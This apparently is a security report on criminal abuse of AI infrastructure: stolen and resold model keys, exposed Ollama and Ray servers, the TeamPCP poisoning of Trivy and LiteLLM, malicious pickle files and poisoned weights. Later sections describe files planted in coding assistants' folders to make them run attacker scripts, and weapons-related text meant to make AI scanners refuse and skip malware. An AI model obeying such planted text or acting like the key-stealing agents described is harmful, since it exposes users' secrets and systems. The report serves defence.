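Google connects Jet Night with over 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours and with a bill of nearly $1 million. The two figures very probably describe one incident, although the press coverage does not always make this clear. Sugue gives the number of calls separately, as having happened "in one case", but Duggan, who read Google's report, attributes both figures to Jet Night and to the same victim organisation. Heaton also links the calls to stolen keys that powered Jet Night.

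- Eight hours contain 28,800 seconds, so 500,000 calls come to about 17 a second.
- A bill of $1 million for 500,000 calls comes to about $2 a call.
- At $60 each, it would take about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover the bill.

There were more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or at least 17 calls a second. That is too fast for a few people typing questions, but 350 agents would reach that rate if each made a call every 20 seconds.

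The average of $2 per call is a maximum because it assumes that the whole bill came from those calls, which may not be true. Google describes its highest daily charges as above $100,000 and gives $1 million as a cumulative total. If a victim had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, Google would probably have given a higher daily figure. If the eight hours accounted for only $100,000, the average would be 20 cents. An average of $2 is still possible, because an agent sends much of its working history back to the model at each step. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $2 pays for 200,000 tokens, about the length of two novels.

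Google thinks Jet Night can make a profit only because someone else pays for the models, and the number of subscriptions shows why. This is an inference, since *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) says Google "believes" the service runs on stolen keys. A low price alone would be weak evidence, because a reseller could also get cheap access by abusing free trials. The incident is stronger evidence, because the calls ran on stolen keys and a company received the bill. Jet Night has also announced outages on its public Telegram channel, and Google thinks these occur when victims notice the theft and cancel their keys.

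The victim can lose far more than the thief gains. If Jet Night had 1,000 customers, it would take in $60,000 a month, about a sixteenth of what this one victim was charged. The seller pays almost nothing for the stolen access, so it has little reason to limit its use. The size of the bill therefore depends mainly on how quickly the account's owner notices and whether the account has a spending limit.

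### Stolen keys that thieves use themselves

Thieves sell only some of the keys they steal. In *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026), CJ Moses reports that between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's network of decoy servers, MadPot, recorded requests from agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source program for testing computer security. The agents sent these requests to decoys that posed as AI services, and the requests included the agents' own notes on the campaigns they were carrying out.

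In the largest campaign, according to Heaton, the agents stole AI keys and the criminals used those keys to access the models that ran the agents. Each successful theft could thus support the search for more keys. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) states that ARTEX has no model of its own and has to connect to an outside provider. Anyone who runs many ARTEX agents for weeks therefore needs steady access to models. Stolen keys are only one way to get it. The FBI found that most of the attackers' installations it had information on used Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek.

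Heaton reports that the agents concentrated on AI gateways such as LiteLLM and on programs for building AI applications, and tried default administrator passwords. They graded each key by whether it worked and what it gave access to. They gave a low value to any key that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because its owner would have revoked it or another thief would have used it by then. But thieves in the Stony Brook experiment drained keys that had been idle for weeks, which is a reason not to rely on thieves ignoring old keys.

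According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, Amazon's evidence comes from decoys rather than from an investigation of a victim's systems. The decoys captured the agents' notes, which reveal the criminals' methods in unusual detail, but Amazon's findings don't show how many companies lost keys or how much they paid. Google's cases include real bills but reveal less about the thieves' thinking.

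Whether a thief uses or sells a stolen key makes little difference to its owner at first, but it matters more to everyone else. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue's publication that protecting these resources would also protect the wider community from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". In Amazon's largest campaign, for example, stolen model access directly supported further break-ins.

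### Pooled accounts and free trials

Criminals can also get cheap, anonymous access to models without stealing anyone's credentials. In a May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described groups that opened large numbers of accounts and pooled them.

One of these groups, UNC6201, which Google links to China, tried to use a publicly available script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script is supposed to handle the whole process, including the puzzles and text-message codes that providers use to check that a new customer is a person. A group can use a trial this way and abandon the account before any payment is due. It also loses little when the provider bans an account, since it can open another.

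Another group with links to China, UNC5673, has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. It used a relay program to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling lets many users share the cost of a few accounts. It also hides who is doing what, because a provider that monitors each account for misuse sees several people's requests mixed together, and one person's requests may be spread over several accounts.

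| Method | Whose account is it? | Who bears the cost? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMjacking with stolen credentials | The victim's | The victim, unless the provider cancels the charges | The victim, by cancelling the credentials and removing anything the thief created; the provider |
| Pooling of accounts | The group's own | The group, which shares the cost among its users | The provider |
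| Abuse of free trials | The group's own, often for a short time | The provider | The provider |

A relay that combines paid accounts can just as easily combine stolen keys, and Google warns that such tools could enable the resale of unauthorised access. A reseller could therefore sell all three kinds of access under one subscription, and its customers could not tell them apart. Providers are better placed to detect resale because they see the traffic from many accounts at once. Google suggests that they look for the network addresses and other traces of known relay services, which could expose a pool even when each account in it looks normal.

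## How are AI servers and graphics processors taken over?

Attackers can take over the processors of a company that runs a model on its own machine, even though the company has no provider account on which they could run up charges. If they can reach the model server over the internet, they may not need to steal a password, because many model servers do not require one.

### Why model servers end up on the open internet

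The model server Ollama requires no login, but it is safe when first installed because, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that an operator who wants to use the model from another computer can change one setting to make Ollama listen on all of the machine's network addresses. If one of those addresses is public and nothing else blocks access, anyone can list the models, use them, copy them or load new ones.

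Some operators expose a server by accident. Many people run Ollama inside Docker, which packages software in isolated containers. The example command in Ollama's Docker instructions makes the server reachable from outside the machine. Ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not block this access because Docker routes traffic around it. Cornelißen also advises companies to check for rented machines that somebody set up "just for testing".

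### How many servers are open

In the latest count, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675 open Ollama servers. Germany had the most, with 1,306, followed by China with 1,130 and the United States with 1,097.

Other counts are far higher. Censys, a company that maps the internet, gives a one-day figure in *Ollama Drama* (2025), and SentinelLABS worked with Censys on a much longer survey. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by the newsletter writer insecurestack, uses data from Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Cyera.

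| Who counted | When | Open Ollama servers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Over 293 days | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys | Scan of all ports |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Shodan search |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | Estimate |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Scan and inspection of model lists |

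SentinelLABS's total counts every server it saw, including the 36% it saw only once, so it is higher than the number open at any one time. About 23,000 servers appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all sightings. These are the most useful to an attacker, who needs a server that stays available.

Honeypots also inflate the figures. These are decoy servers that security researchers run to record attacks, and they imitate unprotected machines. Censys suspected honeypots because over half of the servers it found were in one Amazon network, where more than 70% of machines offered 49 or more services. No machine at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. Censys therefore excluded every machine with more than 45 services, which halved its count.

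The 22-fold rise in servers found through Shodan probably overstates their growth. The security group Cisco Talos found only 1,139 servers with the same search in September 2025, and insecurestack argues that better indexing by Shodan cannot explain the increase. But Censys found 21,100 servers that same month, so most of the servers missing from the Talos search probably existed already. Comparing one company's data over time is more informative. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found 63% more exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds than nine months earlier.

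Rapid7's lower figure is not evidence that operators have been closing their servers, because the count depends heavily on which ports are scanned. More than a quarter of the servers Censys found were on ports other than Ollama's default.

Warning the owners is difficult. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of its data, depending on the method, and many of the other servers were on home connections. Nobody has the control over a home computer that a cloud provider has over its customers' machines, which it can switch off.

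### What strangers have left on open servers

Rapid7 also read the list of models on each server. When a stranger loads or creates a model, its name appears in that list. Rapid7 found signs of outside activity on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%.

The most common sign, found on 3,091 servers, was a marker such as a model name containing "beacon", sometimes with the server's own address in it. On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded a model from a bare network address. This works as a test, because whoever runs that address learns that the server accepts commands and can make outgoing connections. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the owners had probably not checked their model lists for months.

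About 1,190 more entries had names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus". Those models are not open-weight, so Rapid7 thinks the entries were small models that somebody had renamed. A reseller could use such names to pass off a weak model as an expensive one, but the names alone do not prove that anyone did.

On 55 servers, the model names contained encoded paths to password files, cloud settings and other sensitive locations. These look like attempts to exploit Probllama, an Ollama flaw that its developers fixed in version 0.1.34. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* notes that Rapid7 only read the lists of model names, so it could not tell whether these servers ran a vulnerable version or whether any theft succeeded. Rapid7 also warned that counts of exposed servers should leave out likely decoys, which attract this kind of activity.

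### From using a model to controlling a network

An attacker who reaches a model server may only be able to send requests to the model. With greater access, the attacker can run programs on the machine and may then be able to move to other systems.

Attackers can use some AI servers just by sending them requests. Censys sent two harmless questions, such as "What is your purpose?", to each of the 10,600 servers in its study, and about 1,500 answered at least one. When attackers use such a server, its owner pays for the electricity or the rented machine and has less capacity for other work.

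The owner may also face a bill from Ollama. Of the servers Rapid7 found, 79% listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud instead of on the server. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use that account through the open server. Rapid7 did not test this and does not know how many owners had signed in.

SentinelLABS considers servers that support tool calls the most serious risk. More than 48% of the servers in its survey advertised this ability, which lets a model request actions such as running code or querying a database. In Ollama, however, advertising tool support means only that the model can write a tool call. The program that sent the request normally supplies the tool and carries out the action, so a stranger who reaches only the model does not automatically gain access to the owner's tools.

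Rapid7 found embedding models, which convert text into numbers for searching, on 28% of the servers and suspects that many belong to systems that search internal files. The files are usually in a separate database, but if the search application itself is open, a stranger can ask it to summarise a project plan or list the passwords mentioned in the code.

A software flaw can expose information that the model would never have included in an answer. NewMaxx explains that one such flaw, Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482), lets a stranger read parts of Ollama's working memory, which may contain API keys and other users' conversations. Ollama released a corrected version on 25 February 2026, which gave owners ten weeks to install it before Cyera published its findings on 5 May.

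Users of the AI gateway LiteLLM had much less time to patch CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the program itself that is separate from the poisoned LiteLLM release of March 2026. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within about 36 hours of its disclosure, so a company that installs updates once a month would probably have patched it too late.

Some AI software is designed to run programs for anyone who can reach it. Ray, an open-source framework, distributes large computing jobs across a cluster of machines. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting their own jobs to open Ray clusters since September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the victims' processors and collected credentials stored on the clusters.

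Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the missing login was a flaw, because it had told operators to run Ray only inside a protected network. This design is reasonable for a laboratory, but it is safe only if every operator follows the instructions. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's scheduling functions to spread mining software from one cluster to another. Oligo reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, but this figure should be treated with the same caution as the large Ollama counts.

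Attackers can use a hijacked machine to get into other systems, because it often holds credentials for them or has a trusted connection to them. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on a LiteLLM gateway, RAGFlow (which retrieves company documents for a model), and Kestra (which runs automated workflows). All three kinds of software have access to data and credentials and can reach other services.

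An attacker who finds an MCP server with no access controls may be able to use its connections to company systems straight away, without exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password. Some MCP servers also offer a command line.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The security company Pillar Security set up decoys that imitated common mistakes in AI servers and recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. In Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, the company traced some of this activity to a business that resold access to models. The work had three parts:

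1. Scanning: bots search the internet for open Ollama servers, other model servers and MCP servers.
2. Checking: machines linked to a website called silver.inc try placeholder API keys, list the available models and judge the quality of the answers.
3. Resale: silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, advertises on Discord and Telegram, and takes cryptocurrency and PayPal.

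The checks came two to eight hours after public scanning activity, on average. Pillar concludes that the operators either ran their own scanners or watched the results of public services such as Shodan and Censys, which defenders also use to find their own forgotten machines. If the operators relied on a public service, the "scanner" was not necessarily a criminal partner.

Pillar attributes the business to someone using the name "Hecker", mainly because that name appeared in the greeting on the business's administration page and the business shared infrastructure with another service allegedly run by Hecker. This evidence links several online identities but does not identify a person.

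In the full report, Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several groups, including a separate campaign that was looking for MCP servers, although SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* associates all of them with the operation. By late January, the separate campaign made up 60% of the traffic, and Pillar had found no confirmed connection between it and silver.inc, so the resale business's share of the sessions is unknown. The full report gives a recording period of 40 days, but 35,000 sessions at the reported average of 972 attacks a day would take 36 days.

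It is also unclear how much of the model access silver.inc sold came from open servers. An ordinary Ollama server offers open-weight models, which would not be enough for a catalogue of more than 30 providers. The business would also have needed open gateways with provider keys behind them, or stolen keys like those other resellers pool.

### What decoys can and cannot show

Decoy servers can show how soon attackers arrive and what they try. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers from late October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 network addresses.

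Most of these visitors did not use the models. Only about 680 of the addresses, or around 6%, ever asked a model to generate anything. About three quarters of the requests only asked for information such as a list of models or the software version. The headline figure of 426,832 requests is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power anyone tried to steal.

Some visitors may not be criminals. Censys sent questions to thousands of open servers for its research, and on a decoy server those requests would look much like a thief's test of whether a model works. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, sells fraud detection, and Pillar sells protection for AI systems, so both companies have a commercial reason to present all this traffic as a threat.

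Observing more kinds of decoy for longer can reveal more serious attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz recorded credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and attempts to run commands over 90 days. The targets included LiteLLM, MCP servers and several tools for building AI applications. Attackers also sent prompt injections without knowing what system would read them.

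But like Amazon's decoys, these cannot show how many companies attackers reached, how much those companies lost, or how often an ordinary login stopped an attack. Rapid7's survey fills part of this gap because most of the servers it covered belonged to real users, and it suggests that strangers reach a large share of open servers. Only an investigation of a particular victim can establish what those strangers did next.

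### Mining cryptocurrency on an AI gateway

In July 2026, the security company Darktrace published an investigation of a machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy" in Amazon's cloud, where it had detected activity consistent with cryptocurrency mining on 12 June. According to KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, the machine appeared to run a LiteLLM gateway and had permission to use the paid models on Amazon Bedrock.

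SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes the abuse itself as ordinary. Mining software runs on almost any processor, but gateways are poorly suited to it because they rarely need powerful graphics processors. The intruder may have used an automated tool that installs a miner wherever it can, without checking what else the machine could do.

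Mining requires running a program on the victim's machine, while LLMjacking an open model only requires sending it requests. On a self-hosted server, the hardware's capacity limits both kinds of theft, unless the intruder can also rent new machines at the victim's expense. Paid models have no such physical limit. The machine Darktrace examined had permission to use Bedrock, which could therefore have cost its owner far more than the mining did.

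### Running an attacker's AI on a victim's machine

Attackers have also begun to use hijacked models in further attacks. In June 2026, Sysdig described an automated attack program that used an exposed model server for its reasoning. The program needed no paid account, so there was no API key to cancel and no AI provider to notice the misuse. Defenders who watch for traffic to well-known AI services could also miss it, because its requests went to the exposed server instead.

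By October, attackers were using an AI agent to take over exposed models, which it then used to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The security company Symantec discovered the agent, which Markovic (2026) describes in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Such an agent can use each new model it captures, much as the agents in Amazon's decoy study could run on the keys they stole.

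The quality of the captured models limits what such agents can do. About three quarters of the running models that Censys measured took up less than 5 gigabytes, far less than a frontier model would need. Models of that size can write spam and phishing messages, and SentinelLABS expects attackers to use them for such high-volume work, but they are less suited to planning a long intrusion.

An intruder who controls a company's cloud account can avoid that limit by installing a better open-weight model on more powerful machines. Google suspects that UNC6508, the China-linked espionage group that has targeted AI research in North America, ran an open-weight model in clouds it had broken into. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, writes that the group benefits because the victims supply the computing power and outsiders have less opportunity to monitor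 what it does. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see how people use their copies, while a commercial provider can review a customer's prompts and close the account.

The evidence for this case is weaker than some headlines suggest. Gizmodo writes that Google observed the group using a model in this way, but in the sentence Gizmodo quotes from Google's September 2026 report, Google says only that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", including open models that run locally. This shows that the group is interested in the method, but not how often it has used it or what it gained.

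## How are the software packages and model files behind AI systems poisoned?

When an attacker poisons a popular software package, victims install the malicious code themselves, so the attacker does not have to search for exposed keys or open servers. In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, poisoned the AI gateway LiteLLM. It did so by first poisoning a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for security flaws.

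### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

That tool was Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security. Thousands of projects run it in their build systems, the automated machines that test, package and publish software. Trend Micro explains that a scanner needs broad access. It reads settings files, the build machine's memory and environment variables (values passed to programs, often including passwords and keys). Malicious code inside the scanner can read the same data without looking out of place.

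An intruder had already broken into Trivy's code repository in late February, through a badly configured task that ran when outsiders proposed changes. Trend Micro attributes this to someone using the name MegaGame10418, while Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* attributes it to an autonomous AI bot named "hackerbot-claw". Both may be right, since a person could have been running the bot. The intruder stole a privileged GitHub token, a secret string that gives a program access to a GitHub account. According to Integrity360, TeamPCP used access left over from this breach to release a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March.

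LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a reviewed version, so it fetched the poisoned one. The scanner then copied the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new releases on PyPI. Five days later, TeamPCP used the token to publish as LiteLLM.

| Date in March 2026 | Target | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy | Released a scanner that stole secrets from build systems |
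| 20–23 | npm packages | Released CanisterWorm, malware that spreads itself from package to package |
| 23 | Checkmarx, a security company | Poisoned extensions for a code editor and automated tasks for GitHub, including those for its scanner KICS |
| 24 | LiteLLM | Published two malicious versions on PyPI |
| 27 | Telnyx, a communications company | Published two malicious versions of its Python package |

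Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) treats all of these attacks as one campaign. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* adds that TeamPCP used the same methods against Trivy and Checkmarx. The group attacked Checkmarx after Trivy and before LiteLLM, but it stole the publishing token through LiteLLM's use of Trivy, so not every victim exposed the next.

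PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains why such a campaign can keep going. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name similar to a well-known one, and the attacker depends on somebody installing it. TeamPCP instead added malware to packages that many people already used. Some of those people also maintain packages, and the malware collects their publishing tokens, which the attackers can use to poison more packages.

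### What the malicious releases collected

The attackers uploaded the two LiteLLM versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong.

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python reads each time it starts, so the malware would run when any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

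Google calls the group's credential stealer SANDCLOCK. It is an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, keys and similar secrets and sends them to an attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP used it to take cloud keys and GitHub tokens from build systems. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware in its own package looked for:

- environment variables
- SSH keys, which let a user log in to other machines
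- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts
- access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines
- database passwords

The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. According to Integrity360, it also installed a backdoor that regularly checked another address for more programs to run. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* lists a Kubernetes worm among the malware's parts, so one infected machine could expose the others in its cluster. Deleting the package would not have been enough to clean an infected machine.

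Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch discovered the attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account then closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers also controlled the maintainer's account. Users who checked the project's GitHub page would have had trouble confirming the attack.

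### How many people installed them

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine that blocked further downloads. PyPI runs the registry, and its timeline puts the first user report 79 minutes after the upload, so LiteLLM's figure is very probably too low. Snyk's times imply about three hours.

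PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that period. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives over 40,000, but refers to "a compromised version", so that figure may cover only one of the two. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. From this, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the attack fetched the newest version automatically. The rest were presumably set to use an older version and were safe.

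Download counts can overstate the number of victims because build systems often reinstall the same package for every test, so a single company can account for hundreds of downloads. The number of organisations that lost secrets is a better measure. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, reports that the security company CloudSEK put this number at more than 2,500 for the LiteLLM attack. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, gives a figure of more than 1,000 for all of the group's attacks. These figures cannot both be close to the true totals, since the LiteLLM attack was only one part of the campaign.

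Many victims may never have chosen to install LiteLLM. Agent frameworks and MCP servers can include it as a dependency, and those that did not pin it to a specific version would have fetched the malicious one for their users. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official gateway image, a ready-made copy of the whole program, were safe because that image pins its dependencies. The March attack therefore probably reached fewer working gateways than the download figures suggest.

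### Why a gateway is worth more than an ordinary library

A poisoned software library can steal whatever secrets are on the machines that install it. Malicious code in an AI gateway can also reach the keys for a company's model providers, which thieves can use or resell immediately. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the compromise of the LiteLLM gateway could expose large numbers of these keys.

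Google also warned that an intruder with access to a company's AI systems could use its internal models and tools to find sensitive documents, copy them in bulk and learn how to move deeper into the network. Google did not report seeing TeamPCP do this.

Google's Mandiant unit worked on numerous break-ins connected with the campaign and found that TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and data-theft extortion groups. Such a partner can use a stolen cloud key to enter a company's systems, copy or lock its files, and demand payment. Google does not give prices or say how the partners divided the proceeds. It also does not connect the March thefts to Jet Night or other resellers of model access, although such resellers could use AI keys stolen from a gateway.

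### TeamPCP after March

Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Krebs that TeamPCP is "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a structured gang with a single operator. In May 2026, after the source code for the third version of its worm Shai-Hulud appeared online, the group sought recruits by offering $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used the worm in the largest supply-chain attack, measured by how often people downloaded the poisoned packages. According to the security company Dataminr, the group also intended to buy any useful access the entrants obtained, so the prize was a cheap way to find people who could sell it access.

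The same month, TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own code repositories after one of the company's developers installed a poisoned extension. On 11 May, a campaign that researchers named "Mini Shai-Hulud" poisoned more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. According to a LiteLLM bulletin, one of the PyPI packages was the official Python package of the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without using the package. Once a worm's source code is public, finding the worm is no longer good evidence that the original group carried out an attack.

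*Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) summarises Google's September 2026 report on TeamPCP's activity in the second quarter. The group had moved on to large-scale attacks across PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, a public store of packaged software. It published altered copies of MCP servers and added malicious code to GitHub repositories that coding assistants download.

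The group also had a new credential stealer, DUSTMAKER, which places files in hidden project folders such as ".claude" and ".cursor". According to Riley, AI tools treat the files there as ordinary developer clutter. DUSTMAKER is probably the malware Mitchell described, whose planted files make a coding assistant run the attackers' scripts. Developers seldom open these folders, and a new file there looks like ordinary configuration. The files can also outlast the package that brought them, because uninstalling a package does not normally remove files its code has written elsewhere. If a developer shares the whole project with colleagues, the planted files may be included.

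The group's text for AI security scanners consisted of extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the attackers wanted the model inside the scanner to refuse the whole file before examining the malicious code further down. The malware gets through if the scanner records a refused file as having no findings, but a scanner that treats a refusal as a warning would send the file to a person. The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's log analysis in July had a similar effect by accident.

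Police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in August. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that they face 14 charges between them and that the authorities accuse both of being "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency. Underhill (2026), in *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks*, reports that more than 500,000 credentials were stolen in the alleged attacks. Google published its report after the arrests but describes activity from before them, so the report does not show whether the group has continued.

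### The second LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM users received another malicious release. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to 27 May, when a developer accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a system that ran LiteLLM's own coding agents. The team quickly removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

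An intruder used the key on 10 October. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes to code, and LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted one that belonged to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation. The intruder took that token and used it to run tasks on LiteLLM's build system that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. In LiteLLM's other internal systems, the intruder mainly looked for API keys for model providers, which is direct evidence that thieves value a gateway company for its access to models.

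Normally, a LiteLLM release needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The intruder used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the rule anyway.

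In October the attackers used LiteLLM's build system, which they had bypassed in March. The system built and signed the malicious version like any other, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The attack also reached the official gateway images that had been safe in March. The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and three quarters and in the image stores for almost an hour longer.

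*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises an analysis of the malware by the security company SafeDep. Like the malware in version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started. It stole passwords saved in the browser and tokens for AI developer tools. It also read the provider keys stored in the gateway's database, so a company that kept its keys out of environment variables could still lose them.

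Wang calls the intruder only "the threat actor", and the similarity to March is not enough to blame TeamPCP. Both attacks used a credential that should no longer have worked. TeamPCP got into Trivy with access left over from an earlier breach, and the October intruder used a key that LiteLLM already knew it had exposed.

### Model files that run code

A company that runs its own models also downloads model files, usually from a platform such as Hugging Face. These files consist mostly of the model's weights, which are numbers, but some formats can also contain code.

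The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, which the machine-learning library PyTorch has long used for models. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved data, and these can include calling a named function. This is useful for restoring complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run as the file loads, before anyone uses the model, and with the permissions of whoever opened the file.

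Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file starts with a short index that gives the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that loads the file only has to read data. The protection covers only that file, and some models also come with Python code that the user must agree to run. That code can do anything a malicious package can.

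Platforms that still accept pickle files have to scan them. Hugging Face uses Picklescan, which looks for calls to functions it lists as dangerous. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on the platform that Picklescan had not flagged. Both contained code that connected the victim's computer to an address the attacker had chosen, which gave the attacker command-line access to the computer.

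PyTorch normally packs its model files as ZIP archives. Whoever made these two used 7z instead, which the scanner could not open. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open it either, so a victim would have had to unpack the file first. Partly for that reason, ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an active attack.

The pickle data inside was also damaged. Python follows pickle instructions in order, and the malicious ones came first, so they ran before Python reached the damaged part and reported an error. Picklescan required a valid file and failed without a warning. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of hearing from ReversingLabs, and Picklescan's developers changed the tool to handle damaged files.

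Attackers can get past a scanner because it may interpret a file differently from the program that loads it. In December 2025, the software company JFrog described three more ways past Picklescan. In one, a small error in a ZIP archive stopped the scan, but PyTorch ignored the error and loaded the model. Picklescan's developers had fixed these flaws by then, but a scanner of this kind can only catch tricks its developers have anticipated. PyTorch made a more basic change in version 2.6, released in January 2025. By default, it now calls only functions on a short approved list when it loads a model.

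An intruder who controlled a platform such as Hugging Face could replace trusted models with malicious ones, much as TeamPCP replaced trusted packages. Hugging Face found no sign of such replacements after the July 2026 intrusion.

### Models that behave badly

A model's weights can also make it harmful, even if its file contains no malicious code. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, while its other answers stayed almost the same. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the real developer's. An attacker can corrupt the weights by editing them directly, as Mithril did, or by planting examples in the training data.

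The safetensors format does not protect against altered weights, because it stores them the same way as unaltered ones. File scanners cannot detect the change either. Testing the model's answers may reveal the problem, but only if a tester happens to ask about the affected subject or use the phrase that triggers the bad behaviour.

The evidence is also stronger for the first problem than for the second. Attackers have put files that run code on public platforms, whereas Sophos had no evidence of poisoned models outside research, which may be partly because such models are hard to recognise. A company can avoid most of the risk from files that run code by accepting only safetensors files without accompanying code. To guard against poisoned models, it has to decide whether it trusts the developer who trained the model, and then check that the file it downloaded is the one that developer published.

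## How can the code that an AI assistant writes be poisoned?

A coding assistant may write harmful code even if the company using it avoids every malicious package and model file. An attacker can influence the assistant through its model's training data or through the files the assistant reads while it works. An attacker can also exploit the model's mistakes by registering a package name that the model has invented.

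### Planting insecure code in training data

A language model learns from examples which code tends to follow which context. For example, a developer using Flask, a Python toolkit for websites, may need a function that fills in a page and sends it to a visitor. Most public code does this with a secure built-in function, so a model trained on that code will usually suggest that function. An attacker who wants the model to suggest an insecure function instead can publish files that use it in the same context.

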